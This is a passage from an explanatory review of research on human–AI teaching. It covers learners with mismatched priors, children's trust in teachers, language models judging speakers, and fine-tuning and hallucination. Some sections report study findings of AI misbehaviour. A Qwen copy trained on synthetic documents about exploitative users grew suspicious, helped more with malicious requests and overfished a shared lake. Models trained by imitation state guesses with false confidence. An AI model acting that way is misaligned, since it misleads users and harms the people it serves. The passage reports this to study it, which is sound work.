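Suppose the learner assigns the true rule a prior probability of 20 per cent, but the teacher assumes the learner assigns it 80 per cent. Consider first the case where the examples are random and unrelated to the truth. The paper proves that a learner who still treats them as teaching will eventually become certain of one rule, and that the chance of settling on each rule equals the learner's prior probability for that rule. The real learner would therefore settle on the truth in 20 per cent of these random sequences, while the learner the teacher imagines would do so in 80 per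 cent.

With two rules, a learner that starts with a higher belief in the correct rule than another learner keeps a higher belief when both see the same data. The 20 per cent of sequences that would convince the real learner are therefore all among the 80 per cent that would convince the learner the teacher imagines. A teacher who follows the method in effect draws only from that 80 per cent, so the real learner succeeds in 20 cases out of 80, or 25 per cent, and becomes certain of the wrong rule in the rest.

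By the same formula, if the robot gives breakfast a prior probability of 0.4 and the teacher assumes 0.5, then when the teacher wants breakfast, the robot will learn this only 80 per cent of the time, however many objects she puts on the tray. This mismatch lowered the robot's success rate by about one percentage point in a single lesson, but here it lowers it by 20.

An ordinary Bayesian learner that sees independent examples, and knows how likely each is under each rule, reaches the truth from any prior that doesn't exclude it. The cooperative learner can fail because its teacher chooses each example to suit what she thinks it currently believes. If her first estimate is wrong, she chooses every later example to suit beliefs the learner doesn't hold. Cooperation makes learning faster when the priors match, but more data no longer protects against a bad prior. The teacher could avoid the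 problem by asking the learner what it believes, but the model doesn't include that step.

### Two agents or one?

These results allow for differences between teacher and learner, but the plans come from equations in which each side thinks it knows the other's priors and table. Hao, Jhaveri and Shafto (2023), in *Common Ground in Cooperative Communication*, show that if the two really do share everything, they face the same problem with the same solution. Either could solve it alone, so the model in effect describes one agent communicating with itself. Shafto also helped develop the earlier theory, so the paper partly criticizes his own work.

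Hao and colleagues replace the shared table with a weaker definition of common ground. A communication plan is a table that gives a probability for every pairing of example and hypothesis. Common ground consists of two sets of these plans, those the teacher could adopt and those the learner could adopt, given what each knows and assumes about the other. The sets get smaller as the teacher and learner assume more.

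In the tray example, suppose the teacher and learner know only that both wishes are equally likely and that both objects are equally common. The teacher can adopt any plan whose columns each add up to 0.5, and the learner can adopt any plan whose rows each add up to 0.5. Both sets contain a plan in which the newspaper always means reading and another in which it always means breakfast. Either would work perfectly if both used it, but their priors don't favor one over the other. Knowing each other's priors is therefore not enough, as with the red and blue buttons in Fisac and colleagues' example.

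If the two sets of plans overlap, the teacher and learner can agree fully. If not, they can only look for two plans that are close. Hao and colleagues choose the two plans by minimising an objective that rises as the plans move apart and as the teacher's examples differ in frequency from what the learner expects. Another term in the objective determines how much the examples should depend on the teacher's wish. At one weight on this term, all pairs of identical plans are equally good. At a higher weight, a teacher and learner who know only each other's priors will agree on a useless plan, in which the teacher ignores her wish when picking examples. At a lower weight, they accept some disagreement in return for more informative examples.

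The framework describes imperfect common ground but doesn't explain how people and machines acquire it. Hao and colleagues treat that as a separate problem that has to be solved first. Their experiments used simulated agents, and in one experiment, agents with different starting points ended up with different plans.

### What it costs to reach agreement

If teacher and learner lack common ground, they could try to build it by talking. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) calculates how long this might take. Alice, a person, and Rob, a robot, each estimate some quantity on a scale from 0 to 1, such as how well a task is going. They exchange messages until their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. Both reason perfectly, and each knows what kind of information the other has.

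Ignoring constant factors, the number of messages that is enough depends on whether they start with the same prior:

- With a common prior, they need about 1/(δε²) messages, a result from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.
- Without one, they need about D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible states of the task.

Suppose ε and δ are both 0.1. With a common prior, about 1,000 messages are enough, however complicated the task. Without one, 10,000 plus D are enough. If 20 yes-or-no features describe the task, D is 2²⁰, or just over a million, and every further feature doubles it. Alice and Rob use the extra messages in the first stage of the method to construct a shared prior.

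These figures are upper limits, and a better method might need fewer messages. In the published version of the paper, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) proves a lower limit for methods that construct a common prior in a particular way and in which each bit of a message can change probabilities only by a limited factor. With these methods, two agents working on one task must exchange at least about Dν + log(1/ε) bits in the worst case. The distance between the priors, ν, is the sum of the differences between their probabilities, so priors of 50/50 and 60/40 are 0.2 apart. The Dν term shrinks in proportion to this distance. The paper's lower limit for all methods contains neither D nor ν, so a better method might avoid the Dν term.

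Real agents also have to find out where they differ. Nayebi shows that agents who learn about each other's priors by sampling may need at least about 1/ν samples before they can send a useful message, where ν is the difference between their priors. A difference of 0.001 could therefore take about a thousand samples to find. Smaller differences are harder to detect, though they usually do less harm.

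Alice and Rob can also agree on an estimate that is wrong. A person who writes demonstrations for a dataset has no such conversation with the learner.

### From a wrong human model to a wrong reward

A learner can also have the wrong human model for reasons that have nothing to do with teaching, such as a person's habits or false beliefs. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how errors of any kind in the human model affect the inferred reward. Their learner chooses the reward function that makes the person's actions most probable. They measure the error in its human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

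KL = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, Q(a) is the probability the model assigns to it, and the sum is over all actions. The divergence is zero if the model is exactly right.

In the worst case, a small error in the learner's model of the person causes a large error in the reward function it infers. For any task with a continuous range of actions, any human model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person who acts almost exactly as the model predicts, and for whom each demonstrated action is the most likely one. Yet the squared error in the reward function the learner infers for that person is more than half of the largest possible.

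In their example, a person sets a dial somewhere between 0 and 1. She prefers low settings, but she is a billion times more likely to stop in one tiny interval near 1 than an ordinary person with the same preferences. If that interval is a trillionth of the dial wide, she will choose it less than once in a thousand tries, so the human model is almost right about her. But a learner that sees only one choice, from inside the interval, will conclude that she likes high settings.

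Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely. The person's quirk has to coincide exactly with the action in the data, and although no other single point on the dial is more likely, she almost never stops there. They rule out these cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. Suppose one number, θ, describes what the person wants, and a graph shows the logarithm of her probability of taking some action for each value of θ. The graph must curve downwards everywhere, by at least an amount c. It can then have only one peak, so an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises can't become attractive again. Under this condition:

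average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average on the right covers only the situations the person gets into. Making the human model twice as accurate by this measure halves the limit on the squared error.

The condition can fail in ordinary tasks. In a small grid that Hong and colleagues describe, going up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. The condition also fails wherever a choice gives no information about what the person wants, because the graph is then flat.

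Even when the condition holds, the bound can be too high to be useful. For a person with false beliefs about the effects of actions, the paper bounds the KL divergence by a multiple of the error in those beliefs. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the multiple is 1,000.

The tests were more encouraging. Hong and colleagues simulated people moving through three grids who underestimated how often they would slip in an unintended direction, or who cared too little about later rewards. They also simulated Lunar Lander players who misjudged the engines' power or hadn't finished learning the game. In each case, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

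They then collected games from 10 real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The researchers trained one policy to imitate all 10 and used it as the true human behaviour. The learner had to infer where the player wanted to land. Its error fell smoothly as the researchers changed the learner's model of the human step by step from a nearly perfect pilot to the policy that imitated the players.

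However, every step in that test moved the model directly towards the right answer, and researchers improving a model in practice don't know which direction that is. Hong and colleagues conclude that refining a human model will steadily improve the inferred reward, but their theorem shows only that the upper limit on the error falls. The error can still rise below that limit, as in Milli and Dragan's small example, where the model that predicted behaviour better was worse at inferring wishes.

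### Why a threshold removes the protection

The reassuring results hold only if a small difference in priors causes a small change in behaviour, so they break down for a teacher who stops as soon as she thinks she has shown enough. In the tray example, the change is small. If the teacher had known that the robot's prior for reading was 0.6, she would have picked the newspaper for reading with probability 0.607 instead of 0.634. The KL divergence between these two behaviours is about 0.0016, so a robot that expects 0.607 has an almost perfect human model.

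The teacher who washed one cup changes her behaviour abruptly. If she assumes that the robot is just above the point where one cup is enough, she stops 95 per cent of the time. If the robot is actually just below that point and thinks she knows this, it expects her to stop only 5 per cent of the time. Their priors may differ by only 0.02, but the KL divergence between her behaviour and what the robot expects is 0.9 × ln 19, or about 2.65, more than a thousand times as large as in the tray example. The limit that Hong and colleagues prove rises with this divergence, so it offers the robot little protection. The continuity result doesn't apply here. Wang and colleagues point out that methods generally lose continuity when an agent always takes the best option instead of choosing among the options in proportion to their merits.

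The difference between two priors is therefore a poor guide to reliability unless we also know how the teacher decides when to stop. If she assumes that the robot gives the marked-only rule a prior of 80 per cent when it gives 60, both priors are above the threshold, and the robot correctly ends up 97 per cent sure of the rule. But if the threshold lies between the two priors, a difference of only two percentage points leads the robot to the wrong rule.

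## How do learners judge whether to trust what they are shown?

A learner can draw different conclusions from a teacher's silence depending on how far it trusts her. She may not know the answer, or she may know it and want the learner to get it wrong. She may also know the answer and want to pass it on, but assume something that the learner doesn't.

If the teacher is an honest expert, the learner only has reason to doubt whether they share the same assumptions. The woman at the sink knows which cups she wants washed and wants the robot to get it right. If the robot blamed its mistakes on her ignorance or ill will, it would discount everything she showed it, including the marked cup, which does need washing. By doubting only whether she shares its assumptions, it can still accept that the marked cup needs washing, though it has to be more careful about the cups she didn't touch.

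### Putting a number on the doubt

The pragmatic robot in the cup example was certain that its teacher knew its prior. Suppose it is now unsure. It assigns probability q to the possibility that she gives the marked-only rule a prior of 80 per cent and assumes the robot does too. It assigns probability 1 − q to the possibility that she shares the robot's prior of 20 per cent and knows that she does.

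As before, she makes her best choice 95 per cent of the time. If she assumes 80 per cent, stopping after one marked cup is the best way to teach the marked-only rule. If she assumes 20 per cent, it is the best way to teach the all-cups rule. The robot averages over the two possibilities:

P(short demonstration | marked only) = 0.95q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.9q

P(short demonstration | all cups) = 0.05q + 0.95(1 − q) = 0.95 − 0.9q

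Bayes' rule then combines these with the robot's own 20 per cent prior:

P(marked only | short demonstration) = 0.2(0.05 + 0.9q) / [0.2(0.05 + 0.9q) + 0.8(0.95 − 0.9q)]

| q | Probability of the short demonstration if only marked cups need washing | Probability if all cups do | Belief in the true rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 95% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 14% | 61% |
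| 1 | 95% | 5% | 83% |

The robot sees the same cup and has the same prior in every row. The demonstration is evidence against the true rule when q is below one half, uninformative when q is exactly one half, and evidence for the true rule when q is higher. Because the robot starts with odds of 4 to 1 against the true rule, q must exceed 5/6, or about 83 per cent, for the robot to end up favouring it.

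In this case, the demonstration also misleads the robot about its teacher. A robot that starts with q at 50 per cent lowers it to 23 per cent after seeing one cup washed, so it becomes more confident that she shares its view. It does this because it already expects to wash every cup, and a teacher who wanted that and knew what the robot expected would stop early.

Repeating the short demonstration doesn't solve the problem. If the teacher's assumption stays the same from day to day, a robot that starts with q at 0.5 will remain at 20 per cent however often she washes one marked cup and stops, and one that starts at 0.9 will level off at 69 per cent. A teacher who wants only marked cups washed and assumes 80 per cent behaves exactly like one who wants them all washed and assumes 20 per cent. To tell them apart, the robot needs a different kind of evidence, such as an answer to a question or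 seeing the teacher deliberately leave an unmarked cup.

### Judging knowledge and goodwill

Much of the research on whom children trust concerns people who are ignorant or dishonest. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, model this as a single inference. A child hears someone name an object and works out three things together: the correct label s, whether the speaker is knowledgeable (k), and whether she is trying to help (h):

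P(s, k, h | label) ∝ P(label | s, k, h) × P(s) × P(k) × P(h)

In the model, a knowledgeable speaker believes the correct label, and an ignorant speaker believes one picked at random. A helpful speaker tends to choose the label most likely to make the child share the speaker's belief, while an unhelpful speaker tends to avoid that label.

In a simplified version with four possible labels, the child gives each speaker a 60 per cent chance of being knowledgeable and a 60 per cent chance of being helpful. A helpful expert always gives the right label, an unhelpful expert never does, and an ignorant speaker is right a quarter of the time. If someone calls a ball a shoe, a child who knows what a ball is can rule out a helpful expert. That leaves a 56 per cent chance that the speaker is ignorant and a 44 per cent chance that she knows the right label and wants to mislead. If she names three familiar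 objects correctly, the child becomes 98 per cent sure that she is both knowledgeable and helpful.

Shafto and colleagues compared the full model's predictions with the choices of four-year-olds in four earlier experiments. In one, children preferred to learn new words from whichever of two people had named familiar objects more accurately. In another, they preferred their own preschool teacher to a stranger, but switched if the teacher got familiar words wrong and the stranger got them right. When several people named an unfamiliar object, children also sided with the majority against a lone dissenter.

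The remaining experiment tested goodwill. A puppet looked under two cups, one of which hid a sweet, and then pointed to one. At first, all the four-year-olds chose the cup it pointed to. After an experimenter warned them that the puppet always lied, about 77 per cent chose the other cup.

The model's predictions correlated with the children's choices at r = 0.82. It fitted best with a 0.6 probability that a new speaker was helpful and a 0.6 probability that the speaker was knowledgeable. The correlation is less impressive because the researchers fitted these probabilities to two of the experiments and set different ones by hand for the other two, to reflect what the children had been told or already knew.

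Three-year-olds followed the puppet whether or not they had been warned that it was a liar. Shafto and colleagues reproduced this by raising the prior for helpfulness to 0.9 and making it harder to shift. They acknowledge that the three-year-olds may not have understood the word "liar".

An honest expert would pass all these tests, and the model includes no other reason for a child to doubt her. It assumes that the child has no particular expectation about what the speaker believes, so it has no variable for a speaker who misjudges what the child expects. A robot that judged its teacher this way would trust her more with every correct example she gave. At the sink, that extra trust would make it more certain that she had a good reason for leaving out the unmarked cups.

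### Noticing what a teacher left out

Gweon, Pelton and colleagues (2014) showed in *Sins of omission* that six- and seven-year-olds can also lose trust in a teacher who has told them nothing false. MIT News' *The whole truth* describes the procedure. Each child first explored a toy until they had found everything it did. Some had a toy with four buttons, which worked a wind-up mechanism, lights, a spinning globe and music. The others had a toy that looked almost the same but had only the wind-up button. A teacher puppet then showed a pupil puppet only the wind-up mechanism.

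The same lesson covered every function of one toy but left out three functions of the other. Children who knew about the omitted functions rated the teacher as much less helpful.

In a second experiment, the puppet then demonstrated one of a new toy's four functions. Six-year-olds who had seen it give an incomplete lesson explored the new toy more broadly than those who had seen it give a complete one. In Bonawitz and colleagues' study, a teacher's silence about other functions led preschoolers to stop looking for them. These older children gave that silence less weight when the same teacher's silence had misled them before.

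Gweon and Asaba (2015), in *Knowing what he could have shown*, repeated the rating task using videos, with each child judging both a complete and an incomplete lesson. On a scale from 0 to 20, 28 six- and seven-year-olds gave the complete lesson an average of 15.30 and the incomplete one 8.25. The order of the lessons made no difference to them, but it mattered a great deal to younger children:

| Age and order of the lessons | Rating of the complete lesson | Rating of the incomplete lesson |
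|---|---|---|
| Five, complete lesson first | 16.28 | 10.31 |
| Five, incomplete lesson first | 15.28 | 15.25 |
| Four, complete lesson first | 17.94 | 11.25 |
| Four, incomplete lesson first | 15.88 | 14.69 |

All the children knew how many functions each toy had, but Gweon and Asaba suggest that the younger ones still had trouble imagining what the teacher could have shown, and that watching a complete lesson helped them. The table includes 64 children and leaves out another 34 who failed to rate a puppet that misnamed everyday objects below one that named them correctly, so the results may not hold for all children of this age.

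MIT News mentions a related study in which children preferred teachers who skipped what the children already knew or could have worked out, so the children don't seem to object to omissions in themselves. The same omission can make a teacher look considerate or unhelpful, depending on what the learner already knows.

The robot at the sink doesn't know which cups need washing, so it can't judge its teacher on cups as these children judged theirs, but it could judge her on a task it does know. Suppose it knows that only marked plates need washing, and it sees her teach this by washing one marked plate and stopping. She would do so 95 per cent of the time if she assumed the robot leaned towards the marked-only rule, and 5 per cent of the time if she assumed it leaned the other way. Seeing this raises q from 50 to 95 per cent. If her assumptions about plates carry over to cups, one washed cup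 will then raise the robot's belief in the true rule from 20 to 70 per cent, instead of leaving it unchanged.

The experiments with children don't show why the children doubted the puppet and explored. They may have thought it was ignorant, lazy or wrong about what its pupil knew. Melissa Koenig, a psychologist who was not involved in the work, told MIT News that whether children can tell such reasons apart needed further research. *Not by number alone* examines adults' judgments with a Bayesian model that rates a teacher by how carefully he chose his demonstrations, given what he knew. A teacher who knows four functions and shows the least useful one therefore rates lower than a teacher who shows the only function he knows. Across 15 conditions, the adults considered how valuable the demonstrated functions were as well as how many there were.

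### When a speaker means only what she says

Bila and colleagues come close to isolating the doubt about shared assumptions by comparing two speakers, Pia and Lisa. Each gave 20 building instructions, 12 of them incomplete. Pia's omissions were always easy to fill in, while Lisa's often misled. Lisa knew what she wanted and everything she said was accurate, so a listener had no reason to doubt her explicit instructions. But the listener could not count on her to leave out only what was easy to infer.

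All three language models continued to trust what Lisa stated. When an instruction was complete, they built the right structure more than 95 per cent of the time and rated their confidence above 3.85 out of 4, whichever speaker gave it. When something was missing, the models behaved quite differently from one another. In the table, the last two columns come from the experiment in which the models could pay to ask a question:

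| Listener | Fall in confidence with Lisa (four-point scale) | Missing details filled in the usual way: Pia | The same: Lisa | Instructions that led to a question: Pia | The same: Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 0.6 | 98% | 79% | 1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.28 | 89% | 70% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.1 | 92% | 92% | 43% | 48% |
| People | – | – | – | 27.5% | 37.1% |

GPT 5.1 adapted most like the people in an earlier version of the experiment. Its confidence fell steadily as it worked with Lisa, and it trusted Pia's omissions again soon after the speakers changed. Gemini often kept guessing after it moved from Lisa to Pia, a lasting mistrust that was unusual in people. Claude hardly distinguished between the two speakers. The difference in confidence between Lisa's complete and incomplete instructions was larger for people than for any of the models.

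GPT 5.1 most clearly identified Lisa as unreliable but almost never queried her. Gemini and Claude queried Pia nearly as often as Lisa.

People asked Lisa more questions than they asked Pia, even though they got no answers. The size of this difference is hard to compare with the models' results, because people faced no penalty for asking and the figures cover only the half of the sample (40 participants) who asked at least one question.

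Under the game's scoring rules, a model that from the start questioned only Lisa's incomplete instructions could have scored 340 points over the 40 instructions. The reported accuracy and question counts imply average scores of about 225 for Claude, 184 for GPT and 166 for Gemini. Gemini built the right structure 86 per cent of the time and GPT 73 per cent, but Gemini lost more points by asking questions than it gained from the extra accuracy. These figures come from few sessions, in which the three models asked 168 questions in total.

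When Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the speakers, the models tended to describe Pia's instructions as more complete or explicit, although both speakers left out a detail equally often. The models detected that Lisa was harder to follow, but attributed this to how much she left out rather than to whether a listener could fill in the gaps.

### What a model has read about people

A model also starts a conversation with expectations. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, tested whether descriptions of AI users could change these expectations, particularly about people's goodwill. They used a language model to write four matched collections of documents, including news articles, research papers and forum threads, about the same 1,625 uses of AI chatbots. The collections differed only in the main motive they gave the users, which was to help others, to exploit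 others, to advance their own legitimate interests or just to finish the task.

The researchers then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, on each collection of about 11 million words. They tested the copies in a trust game, where the model starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount sent triples, and the other player may send some of it back.

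The table shows the average amounts sent after the model was given a record of ten earlier exchanges. In some tests, a random device instead of a person decided how much to return.

| Other player | Record | Copy trained on helpful users | Copy trained on exploitative users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Generous | $8.60 | $7.30 |
| AI user | Generous | $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Random device | Generous | $8.90 | $9.00 |
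| Person | Exploitative | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device | Exploitative | $5.40 | $7.19 |

The copy trained on exploitative users sent less to people, and much less to AI users with a good record, but it was quite willing to send money to a device, so its training had not made it cautious about money in general. The more trusting copy was not necessarily better at judging people, since it sent an average of $4.30 to someone who had exploited others ten times.

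The copy trained on exploitative users also inferred bad intentions behind 78 per cent of harmless requests, while the other copies and the original model did so for at most 2 per cent. Kumar and colleagues then showed the models five earlier requests from the same user, which suggested either a helpful or an exploitative purpose. For requests that could be innocent or harmful, the exploitative history raised suspicion by 26 to 29 percentage points in the other models. It made no difference to the copy trained on exploitative users, which already suspected almost everyone.

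The amount a model sends is only a rough measure of trust because it also depends on how generous the model is. The copy trained on helpful users gave more to AI users on average, even when those users couldn't return anything. Results for the suspicious copy varied a lot between training runs. The suspicious copy also behaved worse. In a simulation where five agents shared a fishing lake, one suspicious copy in each group caused all 15 groups to run out of fish within a year. The suspicious copy was also more willing than the original model to help with malicious requests.

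The results for a second model, OLMo, were similar but less clear. It sent an unfamiliar person $1.10 after reading about exploitative users and $3.40 after reading about helpful ones. But it expected slightly more money back in the first case, so lower trust may not explain why it sent less.

A small share of training documents can change how a model's answers portray users. When descriptions of exploitative users made up 1 per cent of the training text, Qwen's answers endorsed that portrayal 64.4 per cent of the time, compared with 13.3 per cent after training on ordinary web text alone. The experiments involved no human users, so they don't show how this would affect people.

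### From conversations to training data

Both studies tested already trained models with speakers, users or players. Neither measured how much a model relies on a particular teacher's demonstrations or ratings during training. A model that loses confidence in Lisa can use the earlier conversation, where a correction followed each mistake. If a dataset doesn't record who wrote each example, a model trained on it has no such history for any teacher. Even if the dataset named the teachers, the model would need some cases where the right answer was known, as the children had with the first toy.

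Kumar and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about training from models that learned about users by reading documents. Copies of OLMo began with the same beliefs, and each was trained on one of four incompatible accounts of what people use AI for. In all 240 test answers, each copy endorsed its own account. The researchers did not vary how reliable the documents seemed, and documents that make claims about users differ from demonstrations or preference data. But the models apparently adopted the documents' claims with little scrutiny. Copies of Qwen still disagreed about users' motives after being told that their training had included false information.

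## What happens in language models trained on human answers and ratings?

People who write example answers for a language model usually state facts they know. Training on these answers can teach a model to answer correctly if it has the same knowledge. If it lacks that knowledge, it can instead learn to copy the writers' confidence and answer such questions confidently even when it is wrong.

### Copying an expert's confidence

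Suppose an expert answers questions that each have four possible answers, and she always picks the right one. A model learns from her by behavioural cloning, so it tries to predict what she would write. It knows nothing about the subject and considers all four answers equally likely to be true. Its prediction for each answer is then:

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | truth) × P(truth) = 1 × 0.25 + 0 × 0.75 = 0.25

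The sum covers the four possible truths, and she gives an answer only when it is true. The model therefore picks one of the four answers at random, states it as firmly as she would, and is right 25 per cent of the time.

Training discourages the model from saying that it is guessing. The usual penalty for each example is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what the expert wrote. If the model gives each of four possible answers 25 per cent, the penalty is 1.39. If it gives each answer 20 per cent and "I don't know" the other 20 per cent, the penalty rises to 1.61, because the expert never writes "I don't know". If the expert wrote it for one question in ten, the model would learn to write it at that rate, even though it is guessing on every question.

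*Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), an essay by the AI researcher Leo Gao, describes the general problem. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. An expert with plenty of common sense seldom needs to ask questions, so a model that copies her will seldom ask either, even when it needs to. Instead, it will guess the missing fact and act as if it had observed it. Gao's main worry is that if designers forget to give the model something the expert knew, nothing in its output will alert them.

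Giving the model all the expert's information would not fully solve the problem. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, so a model that copies her but is worse at arithmetic will use one too rarely. Conversely, a model that knows more than its teacher may collect information it doesn't need, then ignore it to reproduce the teacher's less informed decision. Gao considers this less dangerous, though it could lead people to underestimate the model.

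Gao expects miscalibration to persist even in superhuman models trained by imitation, because imitation doesn't reward calibration. Reinforcement learning does, since an overconfident agent gets less reward, but the agent may exploit flaws in the reward function.

In the example, the model's internal probabilities are perfectly calibrated, at 25 per cent for each answer, but its wording is overconfident. Someone who asked the same question several times would get different answers and could tell that the model was guessing, but someone who asked once would see only a confident answer.

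### Treating a guess as evidence

A model's own guess can also mislead it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that box. A model trained on records of her games learns that an opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the real chance is one half.

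The model's error is to treat its own choice as if the expert had made it. Her choice is evidence about where the prize is because she knew, but the model's choice is not. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The two ways of updating are:

If the expert acted: P(situation | action, result) ∝ P(situation) × P(action | situation) × P(result | situation, action)

If the model acted: P(situation | do(action), result) ∝ P(situation) × P(result | situation, action)

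The "do" marks an action that the hidden situation did not influence. The second formula leaves out the middle term of the first, so the model learns only from the result of its action.

What a model infers from an action can depend heavily on whether it treats the action as its own or an expert's. Suppose a gambling machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An imperfect expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The probability it assigns to arm 3 being best rises from 20 to 33 per cent if it treats the pull as the expert's, despite the failure, but falls to 8 per cent if it treats the pull as its own.

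Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. The model that treated its own pulls as if the expert had made them settled on a wrong arm in two of its three runs. In one of these, it pulled the same arm in 19 rounds, although only five of the 20 rounds paid out. The model using the second formula was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of every run.

A language model is in a similar position because each word it writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. In the example with four answers, the expert's stated answer was always correct, so once the model has written "B", it will predict the explanation an expert would give for B. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the conversation already contains what the expert would have known, but say it could be large when the conversation is ambiguous. They also warn that retraining a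 model on its own published text would confirm its errors.

Their remedy is to let the model act during training and have the expert show what she would have done at that point. A fixed collection of demonstrations doesn't record how she would have continued after the model's mistake. Ortega and colleagues described learning from such a collection as an open problem whose solution would require assumptions about what the expert knew.

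### Training on unfamiliar facts

Two teams tested related ideas in 2024 by fine-tuning language models, which means training them further after their initial training on a large body of text. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used a version of Google's PaLM 2 and short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out which questions the model could already answer, they sampled 170 answers to each. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right, which was true of 36 per cent of the facts.

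They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of questions with correct answers and tested them on different questions. The table shows accuracy at the best stopping point and after 50 passes through the data, by which time the model had learned every example:

| Facts in the fine-tuning data | All test questions, best stopping point | After 50 passes | Well-known test facts, best stopping point | After 50 passes |
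|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known to the model | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Barely known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Learning unknown facts eventually made the model fail on many facts it had previously got right. It learned these facts much more slowly than familiar ones, so stopping early prevented most of the harm. Across mixtures of known and unknown facts, a simple formula closely predicted accuracy:

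accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned)

Both quantities are shares of the whole training set. A model that had learned a set of only known facts would score about 44 per cent, and one that had learned a set of only unknown facts would score about 29 per cent. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, on kinds of question absent from the training data.

In another test, Gekhman and colleagues used a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model, and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model answered 59 per cent of the test questions and got 62 per cent of those right. The ordinary version answered everything and got 43 per cent right. Out of 100 questions, the first model would therefore give about 37 right answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong for the ordinary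 version. It avoided many errors but also withheld some answers it would have got right.

The study tested one model on short answers, and took the correct answers from a database rather than from people writing what they knew. Gekhman and colleagues report that the makers of Llama 3, Meta's family of open models, still applied the study's practical lesson by keeping their fine-tuning examples in line with what the model had already learned.

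### What a model says when it has to guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, come closer to testing Gao's argument because they study questions the model can't answer. They propose that a model learns one "blind guess" for all unfamiliar training examples, the reply with the lowest average penalty across them, and that it gives this guess when later asked an unfamiliar question.

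They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, they were always B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25 per cent for each letter, and the second model's approached 50 per cent each for B and C.

In a trivia quiz, a model trained on true answers to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A second model, trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, gave that answer more often as familiarity fell. A third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were not matched to the questions unfamiliar to it, and it gave that answer equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions. A teacher who sometimes answers "I don't know" will therefore not train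 a model to do so when a question is unfamiliar to it unless the teacher's gaps in knowledge coincide with the model's.

Kang and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning, with 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four options therefore scored −1.75 on average. The models guessed when declining to answer also scored −3, but when declining scored 0, they declined more often as questions became less familiar. Under the second rule, answering scores better than declining only if the model has more than a 60 per cent chance of being right. This supports Gao's view that rewards can improve calibration, provided that admitting ignorance scores higher than making a mistake.

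In the same way, a reward model learns to give high scores to claims it can't check if all the unfamiliar answers in its training data are correct. Kang and colleagues compared two reward models for writing biographies and plot summaries. One was trained on scored answers from GPT-3.5, which contained facts unfamiliar to Llama 2. The other was trained on Llama 2's answers, which were mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects, so it learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

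When a model was trained only by imitation, 47 per cent of the facts stated in its biographies were true. Reinforcement learning raised this to 53 per cent with one reward model and 64 per cent with a second, more cautious one. For plots, the figures were 45, 54 and 80 per cent. The imitation-trained model's description of *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show, included a fictitious yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy. The description from the model trained with the more cautious reward model was only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

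### Bluffing or forgetting?

Gekhman and colleagues suggested that learning unknown facts teaches a model to produce answers that its knowledge doesn't support. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) argues instead that the new facts damage the model's memory of related old ones. After the model learned that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning that a place named by a code, "Loc_fcfb42", was in Greece did not cause this harm, even when the model learned many such facts.

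If the model had simply learned to bluff, the coded places should have taught it to bluff too. The paper also shows that training can add new facts without this damage through self-distillation, which keeps the model's outputs close to what they were before. If the model only needs to learn a task and no new facts, freezing some of its parameters also reduces the errors. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that fits this account. After learning a new fact, models become more likely to produce its answer even in unrelated contexts.

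This corrects the explanation of why models lose facts they had learned, but it doesn't explain Kang and colleagues' results, which concern facts the models had never learned. Those results remain the better evidence for Gao's argument. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) also supports the finding that fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts. It reports that a model fine-tuned on a specialist subject correctly answered up to 80 per cent of questions that resembled its training data, but none about newly introduced things with uncommon names.

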